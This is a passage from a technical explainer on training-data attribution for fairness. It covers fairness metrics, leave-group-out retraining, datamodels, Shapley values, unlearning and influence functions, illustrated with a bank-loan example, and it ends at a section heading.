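# Tracing bias in machine-learning models to subsets of their training data

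## What is traced: training data, model parameters and unfair outcomes

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a trained model's behaviour. When a model approves fewer loans for one group of people than for another, or recognises that group's faces less reliably, its owner can use attribution to look for the part of the training data responsible. If the cause is a few hundred wrongly labelled records, or one bad source among many, the owner can then repair the data. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides any attribution problem into three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, which unit of data to attribute it to, and how to measure the link. Most work in the field attributes behaviour to single examples. Because a single record seldom causes bias, the natural unit here is a subset, meaning a chosen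 part of the training data, such as all records that match a description or all documents from one source.

The study of how training data influence a model grew out of statisticians' worries about outliers, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022). A single bad observation can pull a least-squares regression line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), Frank Hampel treated this sensitivity as a derivative of the estimate, and in 1977 R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of how far deleting one observation moves a regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) extended the approach to neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple adjustable units. A year later, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*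 (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) applied it to bias, presenting a way to trace gender stereotypes in numerical representations of words back to individual documents.

### How a model learns from its records

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, debts and years in the current job, along with a label, repaid or defaulted. A simple classifier multiplies each of the three numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability of repayment. It approves applicants whose probability exceeds 0.5. The three weights and the constant are the model's parameters, written together as θ. The same terms apply to large language models, which have billions of parameters.

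Training means finding parameters that fit the records, and a loss function measures how poorly they fit. For this kind of classifier, the usual loss on a record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave a borrower a 0.6 chance of repaying and she repaid, the loss is 0.51. If she defaulted, the loss is 0.92. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all records.

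The gradient shows which way to go. It is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope states how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. For the income weight and a single record, the slope works out as (p − y) × x, where p is the predicted probability, y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, and x is the borrower's income on a standardised scale. With x = 1.5, the borrower above gives (0.6 − 1) × 1.5 = −0.6. A gradient-descent step moves the parameters a little way against the slope:

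new θ = old θ − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With η = 0.1, an income weight of 0.50 becomes 0.56. If the bank had recorded the same loan as a default, the slope would have been +0.9 and the weight would have dropped to 0.41. Each record changes the model through steps like these, and a wrong label reverses their direction.

In practice, each step averages the gradient over a batch, the set of examples used in one training iteration (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). With batches of 100, the bank needs 100 steps to go through its records once, which is called an epoch. A run usually has many epochs. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks for 300. Engineers often save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Every neural-network run involves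 at least two random choices, the starting parameters and the order of the records, which the software reshuffles at each epoch. A number called the seed fixes these choices. A classifier as simple as the bank's ends up at nearly the same θ from any seed if trained long enough, but a neural network generally does not.

### Putting a number on unfairness

The bank checks its model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, whose records it kept out of training.

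| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Repaid their loan | 60 | 40 |
| Approved by the model | 60 | 40 |
| Approved, and repaid | 54 | 36 |
| Approved, but defaulted | 6 | 4 |

Write Ŷ = 1 for "the model approves", Y = 1 for "the borrower repays" and G for the group. A fairness metric condenses the table into one number, and five of them recur in the research on tracing bias:

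- The statistical parity gap, also called the demographic parity gap, is the difference between the approval rates P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) and P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). Here it is 60/100 − 40/100 = 0.20.
- Equal opportunity looks only at people who repay. It compares the true-positive rates (TPR), P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G), across the groups. These are 54/60 and 36/40, both 0.90, so the gap is zero.
- Average odds brings in the false-positive rate (FPR), P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G), which is the share of defaulters whom the model approves. The metric is the mean of the two gaps, (|ΔTPR| + |ΔFPR|)/2. The false-positive rates are 6/40 = 0.15 and 4/60 = 0.067, which gives about 0.04.
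- Predictive parity asks whether an approval means the same thing in both groups. It compares P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G), the share of approved borrowers who repay. That is 0.90 in each, so again there is no gap.
- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest value of P(Ŷ = Y | G) in any group. The model is right about 88 people in group a and 92 in group b, so the figure is 0.88.

The same 200 decisions are therefore fair by two of the metrics and clearly unequal by another, while worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for group a, the one that gets more loans. Definitions also vary. Ganesh and colleagues average the absolute gaps, as above, but the toolkit described in *AI Fairness 360* (2018) keeps the signs, so a true-positive gap in one direction can cancel a false-positive gap in the other and produce a misleading zero.

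The disagreement between metrics is not a quirk of the example. In 2016 it became a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that the score marked black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because one identity ties the quantities together for any classifier:

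FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this formula, p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome; PPV is the positive predictive value, which predictive parity equalises; and FNR, the false-negative rate, is 1 − TPR. The false-positive rate is 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.90 = 0.15 for the bank's group a and 0.667 × 0.111 × 0.90 = 0.067 for group b. If two groups have equal PPV and equal FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ unless the classifier is perfect. In the COMPAS data the base rates were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that equal opportunity is compatible with predictive parity when base rates differ, but the false-positive rates are then unequal, as in the loan example.

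*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice of fairness measure on the harm each kind of error causes. Equal false-positive rates matter most where a false positive means detaining a person who would not have offended, while equal false-negative rates may matter more for a screening test that only triggers a second look. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a lender can satisfy statistical parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, and that the measure rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups' repayment rates differ. Statistical parity is still used, partly because it can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports it alongside gaps based on error rates. The measure has to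 be chosen before tracing begins, because the bank has a gap of 0.20 to explain under statistical parity but no gap to trace under equal opportunity.

### How data makes a model unfair

None of these metrics identifies the cause of an unfair outcome. Hardt and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that any test that uses only predictions, outcomes and group membership will fail to distinguish some situations that arose in different ways and that people might judge differently. The causes arise before the model makes its predictions, and they need different fixes.

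*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes because his labels are human assessors' ratings, which show the same prejudice in the new records as in the old ones.

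A model can produce unfair outcomes because its training data has too few records of a group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse on several categories of picture from under-represented countries. Sampling in proportion to the population does not solve this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will still have few records in the data. Methods that trace bias to a subset of the training data cannot identify missing records, but they can find the surplus from other groups. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, report that their estimates often pointed to changing majority-group records into minority-group ones.

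Faulty measurement produces much the same effect as a prejudiced assessor's labels. Police data use arrests as a proxy for crimes, but the same conduct leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that officers patrol more heavily. Similarly, a factory that watches one group of workers more closely will record more of their mistakes. Purely random errors would average out with enough data, but errors that differ between groups do not. Accurate records can also lead to unwelcome results. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and an image search for chief executives that reproduces that share accurately reflects the world at that time. Whether it should do so is a question of values, which inspecting individual records cannot settle.

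Accidental correlations are harder to spot. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image network to tell blond from dark hair on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, so gender was a useful shortcut for predicting hair colour. On new pictures, the network was 94.8% accurate overall but 41.1% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. On the training pictures, it was at least 99.9% accurate in every group, so someone looking for the source of the bias in its training mistakes would have found almost no mistakes to examine. Deleting a sensitive column from a table does not remove the risk of bias either, because a model can often reconstruct that column from the others.

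### The counterfactual question

Let D be the full training data, θ(D) the parameters that training produces from it, and F(θ(D)) the unfairness of the resulting model, where F is the chosen metric computed on people outside the training data. The question is what the same training procedure would have produced from D∖S, the training data without a subset S.

parameter shift = θ(D∖S) − θ(D)

influence of S on F = F(θ(D∖S)) − F(θ(D))

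If the bank's gap is 0.20 with the records of one branch office and 0.14 without them, the influence of removing those records is −0.06. Yao and Liu and Brunet and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number marks data that made the model more biased. Removing the records in S gives them a weight of 0, but an analyst can also give them any weight between 0 and 1, or ask, as Yao and Liu do, what would have happened with different labels or with similar people from another group.

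A subset of the training data can change the model's parameters a lot but move very few applicants across the approval threshold. Even a small change in the parameters can matter if many applicants from one group are close to that threshold.

The question is how the outcome would differ if only the training data changed, and the answer can depend on the rest of the training procedure. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the model's design, the training algorithm, the remaining data and even the random seed can all alter an example's influence. In an experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, a training method that minimised the loss of the worst-off group and stopped early raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 88.3% on the same CelebA photographs. The shortage of blond men was therefore a cause of the first model's failures only in combination with the way it was trained.

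A "training cycle" can mean either a single pass over the data within a run, called an epoch, or a complete retraining from fresh parameters, as when a bank rebuilds its model every quarter. To follow a subset through one run, an analyst compares checkpoints to see whether its records influenced the model more in epoch 3 than in epoch 30. To follow it across complete retrainings, the analyst compares finished models, some trained with the subset and some without. Ganesh and colleagues measured fairness over epochs 100 to 300 of a single run and over 50 separate runs, and distinguished the two kinds of variation.

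## Measuring a subset's effect by training without it

The surest way to learn what a model would have been like without part of its data is to train it again without that part. Researchers call this leave-group-out retraining, and it is the standard against which they check cheaper estimates. A bank that suspects the records of one branch office would proceed as follows:

1. Fix the recipe. This covers the model's design, the loss function, the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training, as well as the fairness metric and the held-out borrowers used to calculate it.
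2. Train a model on all 10,000 records, which gives θ(D).
3. Remove the branch's records and train another model from fresh starting parameters, which gives θ(D∖S). To reweight the records instead, multiply their loss by the chosen weight.
4. Calculate the fairness metric for both models and subtract.

The new model has to start afresh, because one that continued from θ(D) would already have learned from the branch.

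A model of the five numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 can be simple enough to retrain by hand. Suppose it has a single parameter θ, which is its guess for every number, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the number. The mean gives the lowest average loss, so training sets θ to 50/5 = 10.

| Removed | Mean of the rest | Parameter shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 11.5 | +1.5 |
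| 6 | 11 | +1 |
| 8 | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| 30 | 5 | −5 |
| 8 and 30 | 4 | −6 |

Removing 30 halves the parameter. Giving it half its weight instead moves the mean to 35/4.5, or about 7.8.

### Making the comparison fair

Removing a branch also makes the training set smaller, which can change a model whatever the records contain. The usual control is to remove a random subset of the same size instead. In the five-number dataset, removing one of the other numbers raises the mean by between 0.5 and 2, so a fall of 5 is well outside the range expected from losing one number. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) used this control on an image generator trained on art. It compared generators retrained without the pictures that its attribution method scored highest with generators retrained without an equal number of random pictures, and found consistent differences. If most of a branch's customers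 belong to group b, the bank also needs a control subset with the same mix of groups and outcomes. Otherwise it cannot tell the effect of losing this branch from the effect of losing any records of group b.

The bank also has to decide how long to train the model without the branch. If the branch supplied 1,000 records, removing them shortens an epoch from 100 steps to 90, so 300 epochs take 27,000 steps instead of 30,000. Training for 333 epochs makes the number of steps nearly equal, but uses each remaining record 333 times instead of 300. Either choice changes something besides which records are included, so if the result depends on the choice, the branch's records don't fully explain it.

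Two neural networks trained on identical data can differ in fairness because they used different random seeds, so comparing one model trained with the subset to one trained without it is weak evidence of the subset's effect. Training several models of each kind and comparing their average fairness is more reliable. It also helps to train the models in pairs, with both models in a pair given the same starting parameters and, as far as possible, the same order of records.

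### Why the parameters are not enough

The parameter shift is easy to interpret for the mean of five numbers and for the bank's simple classifier, where a lower income weight means that income counts for less. But in a neural network, very different parameters can compute the same function. For example, a tiny network that outputs v × max(0, w × x) returns 6x for any positive x and zero otherwise when w = 2 and v = 3. It does the same when w = 6 and v = 1, although the two parameter vectors are about 4.5 apart. In a larger network, swapping units within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves every output unchanged.

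A large distance between two networks' parameters is therefore no evidence that the removed subset mattered, and a small distance does not rule it out. *ModelPred* (2021) predicts a model's learned parameters from its training data and judges success by the distance between the predicted and actual parameters. The paper lists this measure as a weakness and suggests looking for one that reflects how differently the two models predict. Most retraining studies compare the models' outputs directly. The bank would compare the two models' predicted probabilities for each held-out applicant, count the decisions that changed, and compare the gap between the groups.

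### Spreading the cost over many subsets

If the bank suspects one branch, it needs two models per seed. If it has 20 branches and suspects none in particular, it needs 21 per seed, one trained on all the data and 20 that each leave out a different branch. Leave-one-out retraining does the same for single records, which takes 10,001 runs for 10,000 records. Its results are also often useless for neural networks. Deng and colleagues report that on large modern datasets, a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several starting points.

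Removing one subset at a time also misses redundant causes. Suppose two branches recorded defaults in the same prejudiced way, and the approval gap is 0.20 with both in the data, 0.20 with only one, and 0.12 with neither. Removing either branch alone doesn't change the gap, so both look harmless. The bank has to try removing combinations of branches to notice the problem.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with random combinations. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a trained model's output from a list of the examples it trained on. To build one, they drew a random half of the training set, trained a network on it, recorded the network's output for one test image, and repeated this with many other random halves. They then fitted a regression:

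predicted output = β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over every training example i in the subset

Each weight βᵢ estimates how much the presence of example i in the training set raises the output. The output here is the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. Because there are so many weights to estimate, the regression includes a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Without the penalty, a regression fitted to 300,000 trained networks gave worse predictions than one fitted to 10,000 with it.

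Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set and ran each network on every test image. Training a network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 networks trained on the same half. The average is the right target because no formula based on the data alone can predict the part of a network's output that comes from its random seed.

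For tracing bias, removing chosen examples is a more relevant test than drawing random halves. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images that various methods had marked as important for a given test image, then retrained. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 particular training images (0.4% of the total) was enough to make the networks misclassify the test image.

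Datamodels can still mislead when the subset of interest differs in size from those used for the fit. For example, a datamodel fitted to the means of all ten three-number subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 can reproduce every mean exactly, with a constant of 10 and a weight of (z − 10)/3 for each number z. The number 30 then has a weight of 6.7, which implies that removing it from the full dataset would lower the mean by 6.7. Removing it actually lowers the mean by 5, because each number affects a mean of five numbers less than a mean of three. Ilyas and colleagues saw something similar with real networks, where the subset size that gave the best predictions depended on the kind of removal being predicted.

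The bank could use the same design with branches in place of images and the approval gap in place of the margin, which would leave only 20 weights to estimate. Deng and colleagues describe a related method for language models, RegMix, in which the regression uses each source's share of the data.

### Dividing the effect fairly

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied them to training data. Let V(P) be the score of a model trained on a set of sources P. To value source i, imagine adding the sources one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when i joins those already present:

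value of i = the average, over all orders, of V(P ∪ {i}) − V(P)

In the example of the two prejudiced branches, whichever is added first raises the gap by 0.08 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.04. The method detects the shared cause that removing one branch at a time missed. Ghorbani and Zou showed that, up to a constant factor, it is the only method that satisfies three conditions: a source that never changes the score gets zero, sources with equal effects get equal values, and if the score is a sum of several scores, each source's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

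An exact calculation needs a model for every possible combination of sources, or just over a million models for 20 sources. Ghorbani and Zou instead added sources in random orders, retrained after each addition, and averaged the changes in score for each source. They stopped partway through an order once the score came close to that of a model trained on the full data, and counted the remaining sources as adding nothing. According to Deng and colleagues, the number of training runs this method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of sources, while for newer estimators it grows only slightly faster than the number of sources.

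| Design | Training runs | For 10,000 records from 20 branches |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one branch out | branches + 1 | 21 |
| Leave one record out | records + 1 | 10,001 |
| Datamodel over branches | chosen by the analyst | at least 21, in practice many more |
| Shapley values of branches, 100 random orders | up to 100 × branches | up to 2,000 |
| Shapley values of branches, exact | 2 to the power of the number of branches | 1,048,576 |

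Averaging over ten seeds multiplies most of these figures by ten. The designs need far less compute for 20 sources than for 10,000 records, which suits the search for biased subsets.

In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou assigned a value to each of 22 British health centres that supplied medical records. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for a model that predicted colon cancer. A likely reason is that age was the strongest predictor overall but did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed people in Nottingham's records.

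Ghorbani and Zou also tested a classifier that guessed people's gender from photographs. Only 21% of the people in its training images were women and 5% were black, while the test set was balanced by sex and skin colour. They removed the images with negative values, weighted the rest by their value and retrained the network's top layer. Accuracy on 400 held-out test images rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. Every image with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. Because they removed and reweighted images at the same time, we cannot tell how much the removal contributed. They also measured overall accuracy on the balanced test set instead of the gap between groups.

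A Shapley value also does not predict how deleting a subset will change the gap. Each of the two prejudiced branches has a value of 0.04, but deleting only one leaves the gap at 0.20. The bank should use Shapley values to divide responsibility and leave-group-out retraining to decide what to delete.

### Scoring the cheaper estimates

Few people can train thousands of models, so most attribution methods calculate a score for each training example from one or a handful of trained models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to check such scores against retraining. The analyst draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. For a given test example, the attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the training examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between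 these predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs, averaged over test examples. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets perfectly and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. Between 100 and 500 retrained models are enough to estimate it.

A method can get a perfect LDS even if the effects it predicts are the wrong size. Suppose each of the five numbers is scored by how much its presence raises the mean. The scores are the shifts in the table with their signs reversed: −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 5. They add up to −4.5 for the subset {2, 4, 6}, whose mean is 4, and to 3.5 for {6, 8, 30}, whose mean is 14.7. The summed scores put all ten three-number subsets in the right order, so the LDS is 1, but they place these two subsets 8 apart when the means differ by 10.7. Someone who needs to know whether a deletion would bring a gap of 0.20 down to 0.15 or to 0.05 needs the size of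 the effect as well as the right order.

Using random subsets also makes the test less suitable for tracing bias. A random half of the bank's records contains about half of every branch's records, so none of the retrained models in the test was trained without a whole branch. A method could do well on random halves and still misjudge the effect of removing a whole branch.

Typical scores are low. On GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, *LoRIF* (2026) reports an LDS of 0.34 for one of its best settings. Part of the shortfall comes from seed noise in the retrained models, which no attribution method could predict. For models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, where hundreds of retrainings were infeasible, *LoRIF* uses a substitute called the tail-patch score, which measures the effect of training the finished model a little more on the examples that a method ranks highest.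 On GPT-2 small, the tail-patch score and the LDS agreed closely for all but one of the methods tested. But the tail-patch score measures the effect of seeing a few examples again, which differs considerably from the effect of removing a large subset.

### Retraining a smaller model instead

Another way to save money is to retrain a small model and assume the large one would change in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption on language models. They built ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by selection methods. They trained models of several sizes, from 40 million to 760 million parameters, on each set and measured their loss on six test sets. If data affects small and large models alike, a training set that gives the small model a low loss should do the same for the large one.

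The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of the largest models, although the smaller models took 175 times less computation to train. Some small models were useful predictors even on tests where their own answers were no better than guesses. The smallest models, which took 370 times less computation, predicted the largest models' losses poorly on two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions. Agreement was also weaker on individual questions than on averages, particularly for SQuAD.

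The same researchers tried the idea with image classifiers, calculating attribution scores on small networks and checking them against retrained large ones. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the small networks were 1,000 times smaller. The small networks' scores were therefore almost as good as the large network's own, though an LDS of 0.21 is low to begin with.

These results make small models a reasonable first filter for suspicious sources. They give weaker support to exact claims about bias, because Khaddaj and colleagues measured loss rather than unfairness, and compared whole training sets instead of removing one source from a mixture. Their academic budget also limited them to language models that are tiny by current standards.

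### Unlearning instead of retraining

Machine unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts it until it behaves as if it had never seen the subset. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) used it in *GUDA* to estimate how much each group of training images contributed to a picture made by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. For each group, they trained the finished model a little further to steer its handling of that group's images towards what the other groups would suggest, while keeping its behaviour on those other groups unchanged. They then used a standard approximation to compare the picture's probability under the original and adjusted models. A large drop indicates that the group contributed a lot.

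GUDA, which uses unlearning in place of retraining, was also tested on a CIFAR-10 generator. The generator was retrained ten times, leaving out one class each time, and the original model made 2,048 pictures. GUDA and retraining identified the same class as the main contributor for 72.7% of the pictures, compared with 10% expected by chance. GUDA took 2 hours and 2 minutes, and retraining took 207 hours and 47 minutes. Picking the class whose images looked most similar agreed with retraining for 66.2% of the pictures, and the best gradient-based method for 71.6%, so GUDA's main advantage was its speed relative to retraining. TRAK, which had done well on classifiers, agreed for only 11.8%. Every method agreed poorly with retraining below the top contributor. GUDA's rank correlation over all ten classes was only 0.27.

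The task was harder for artistic styles. Murata and colleagues took Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, trained it further on 60 styles, and traced 320 pictures to 16 of them. GUDA identified the same main style as retraining for 45.6% of the pictures, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity. The retrained models all started from the public version of Stable Diffusion, so leaving out a style removed it only from the further training, and the models kept anything the public version had already learned about it.

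Some of the disagreement may also come from the retrained models, since a different group could have ranked first with another seed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) notes that researchers commonly test unlearning on a single original model and vary only the seed of the unlearning step. It argues for training several original models.

A more radical option is to build the model so that sources can be removed exactly. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) describes image generators made of parts that can be recombined, without retraining, to give the exact model for any subset of the sources. Leave-group-out comparisons and Shapley values would then take little compute, but only for generators designed this way from the start.

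## Estimating the parameter shift without retraining: influence functions

Leave-group-out retraining needs at least one new training run for every suspected subset. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating the parameter shift from the finished model, using the gradient of the removed example and the curvature of the loss. For a model as simple as the bank's classifier, the estimate for a single record is usually close to the result of retraining. For neural networks it can be far off, mostly because the formula used in practice estimates something slightly different from the effect of retraining.

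### The formula in four steps

Calculus describes the effects of small changes, so influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record by slightly reducing its weight, calculating how the best parameters change, and extrapolating to full removal. Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i, L(θ) is the average loss over all n examples, and θ denotes the parameters that minimize L.

1. Subtract a small multiple ε of example k's loss from the average, so that training minimises L − εℓₖ. At ε = 0 the example has its full weight of 1/n, and at ε = 1/n it has none.
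2. The gradient is zero at the lowest point of a smooth function. So ∇L(θ) = 0 before the change, and ∇L(θ + Δ) − ε∇ℓₖ(θ + Δ) = 0 at the new optimum θ + Δ.
3. For a small shift Δ, the gradient of L grows in proportion to the shift: ∇L(θ + Δ) ≈ HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ. Example k's own gradient barely changes, so the condition becomes HΔ ≈ ε∇ℓₖ(θ).
4. Multiply both sides by the inverse H⁻¹ to get Δ, and set ε = 1/n.

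θ(D∖k) ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ)

Koh and Liang add weight to the example instead of taking it away, so their version has a minus sign.

The factor 1/n is the example's share of the average loss, so one record matters less in a larger dataset. The gradient ∇ℓₖ(θ) is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest. Training on the example pushes the parameters against this direction, and removing the example removes that push. If the model already predicts the example well, the gradient is small. For example, the slope of −0.6 calculated earlier for a borrower who repaid would have been only −0.015 if the bank's classifier had given her a 0.99 chance of repaying.

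Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ amounts to dividing it by the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of the optimum, the parameters barely move, because a larger shift would sharply raise the loss on the remaining records. The same gradient moves them much further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat.

### Checking it on five numbers

In the model that guesses a single value θ for the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the loss on a number z is (θ − z)². The average loss has slope 2(θ − 10) and curvature 2. At θ = 10, the loss on 30 has a gradient of 2 × (10 − 30) = −40, so the estimated shift from removing it is

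(1/5) × (1/2) × (−40) = −4

This puts the new parameter at 6. Retraining gives 5.

| Removed | Estimated shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.6 | +2 |
| 4 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| 6 | +0.8 | +1 |
| 8 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 30 | −4 | −5 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but each is a fifth too small because the formula divides by the curvature of all five numbers, including the one being removed. Without 30, the curvature in step 2 is 2 − 2/5 = 1.6, and dividing by that gives the exact shift, −8/1.6 = −5.

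Koh and Liang include this correction at one stage of their derivation, then drop it because it becomes negligible as ε shrinks. For the mean of 10,000 numbers, dropping it would make the estimate just 0.01% too small. Keeping the correction turns the formula into a Newton step, a standard technique in optimisation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the Newton step is much more accurate, and that Pregibon had noticed in 1981 how well it works for logistic regression, the kind of classifier the bank uses. But the Newton step needs a new Hessian inversion for every subset, and its estimates for single examples don't add up to its estimate for a group. The formula without the correction avoids both problems, but its error can grow with the size of the subset.

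### From a parameter shift to a measured quantity

Few people care about the income weight for its own sake. Suppose F is some quantity calculated from the model, such as its loss on held-out borrowers, and that it changes smoothly with the parameters. Its gradient ∇F states how fast F rises with each parameter. Multiplying each parameter's shift by the matching slope and adding up the results gives the estimated influence on F:

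F(θ(D∖k)) − F(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇F(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ)

For the five numbers, let F be the squared error on a new number, 20. At θ = 10, F is 100 and its slope is −20. The formula predicts that removing 2 changes F by −20 × 1.6 = −32, while retraining gives −36. It predicts that removing 30 raises F by 80, but retraining gives 125. The formula treats the curved function F as a straight line, so large shifts add a second error to the one already in the estimated shift in θ.

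An approval rate is not smooth in this sense, because it stays constant until an applicant's score crosses the threshold, then jumps. Analysts usually replace it with the average predicted probability.

Multiplying in the right order reduces the computation the formula requires. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that one can first combine ∇F with H⁻¹, which is the computationally demanding step, and then multiply the result by each training gradient in turn. To score every record, the bank would need one hard calculation and 10,000 easy ones, compared with 10,001 training runs for leave-one-out retraining.

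Koh and Liang used influence functions to trace a failure that affected one group of people. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data had 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who were not, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's parameters were little help in finding the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child and calculated the influence of every training record on the loss, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record. The three readmitted children had made the prediction worse, and the fourth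 had made it better.

This case was easy because the cause was planted and the model satisfies the formula's assumptions. Most research since then has tried to extend the calculation to larger models.

### Making the Hessian manageable

The bank's classifier has four parameters, so its Hessian is a 4 × 4 matrix. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Storing it at 4 bytes per entry takes about 4 terabytes, and inverting it takes on the order of a million cubed operations.

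Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian H. Multiplying H by a vector v takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeating that step can produce H⁻¹v. In the LiSSA algorithm, each step replaces the previous answer r with v + (I − H)r, where I is the identity matrix. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and v = 1, the answers 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 approach the correct value of 2. Convergence is much slower in flat directions. If the curvature is 0.01, the correct value is 100, and the answer has reached only about 64 after 100 steps. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of steps, and each new quantity F requires a new run.

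#### Damping

Flat directions cause trouble even when computing power is plentiful. Consider again the tiny network that outputs v × max(0, w × x), and suppose it has learned w = 2 and v = 3 from a single record with x = 1 and the target 6. Any other pair of positive weights whose product is 6 fits equally well. The Hessian of the squared error is

| | w | v |
|---|---|---|
| w | 18 | 12 |
| v | 12 | 8 |

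The Hessian's determinant is 18 × 8 − 12 × 12 = 0 because the loss is constant along the curve of equally good weights. The Hessian therefore has no inverse, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal and so raises the curvature in every direction by λ. Suppose an example's gradient is 1 in each of two directions, with curvatures of 2 and 0.02. Ignoring the factor 1/n, the undamped shifts are 0.5 and 50. With λ = 0.1 they become 0.48 and 8.3. Damping barely changes the shift in the steep direction but removes most of the shift in the flat one, whether or not that shift was real. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small λ may not guarantee that the damped Hessian is invertible, while a large one obscures the differences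 in curvature that the Hessian is meant to capture.

Along with damping, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Away from a minimum, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, and a small λ will not always correct that. G keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the network's own curvature by treating those outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual loss functions, G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI always has an inverse when λ is positive.

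#### Kronecker factoring

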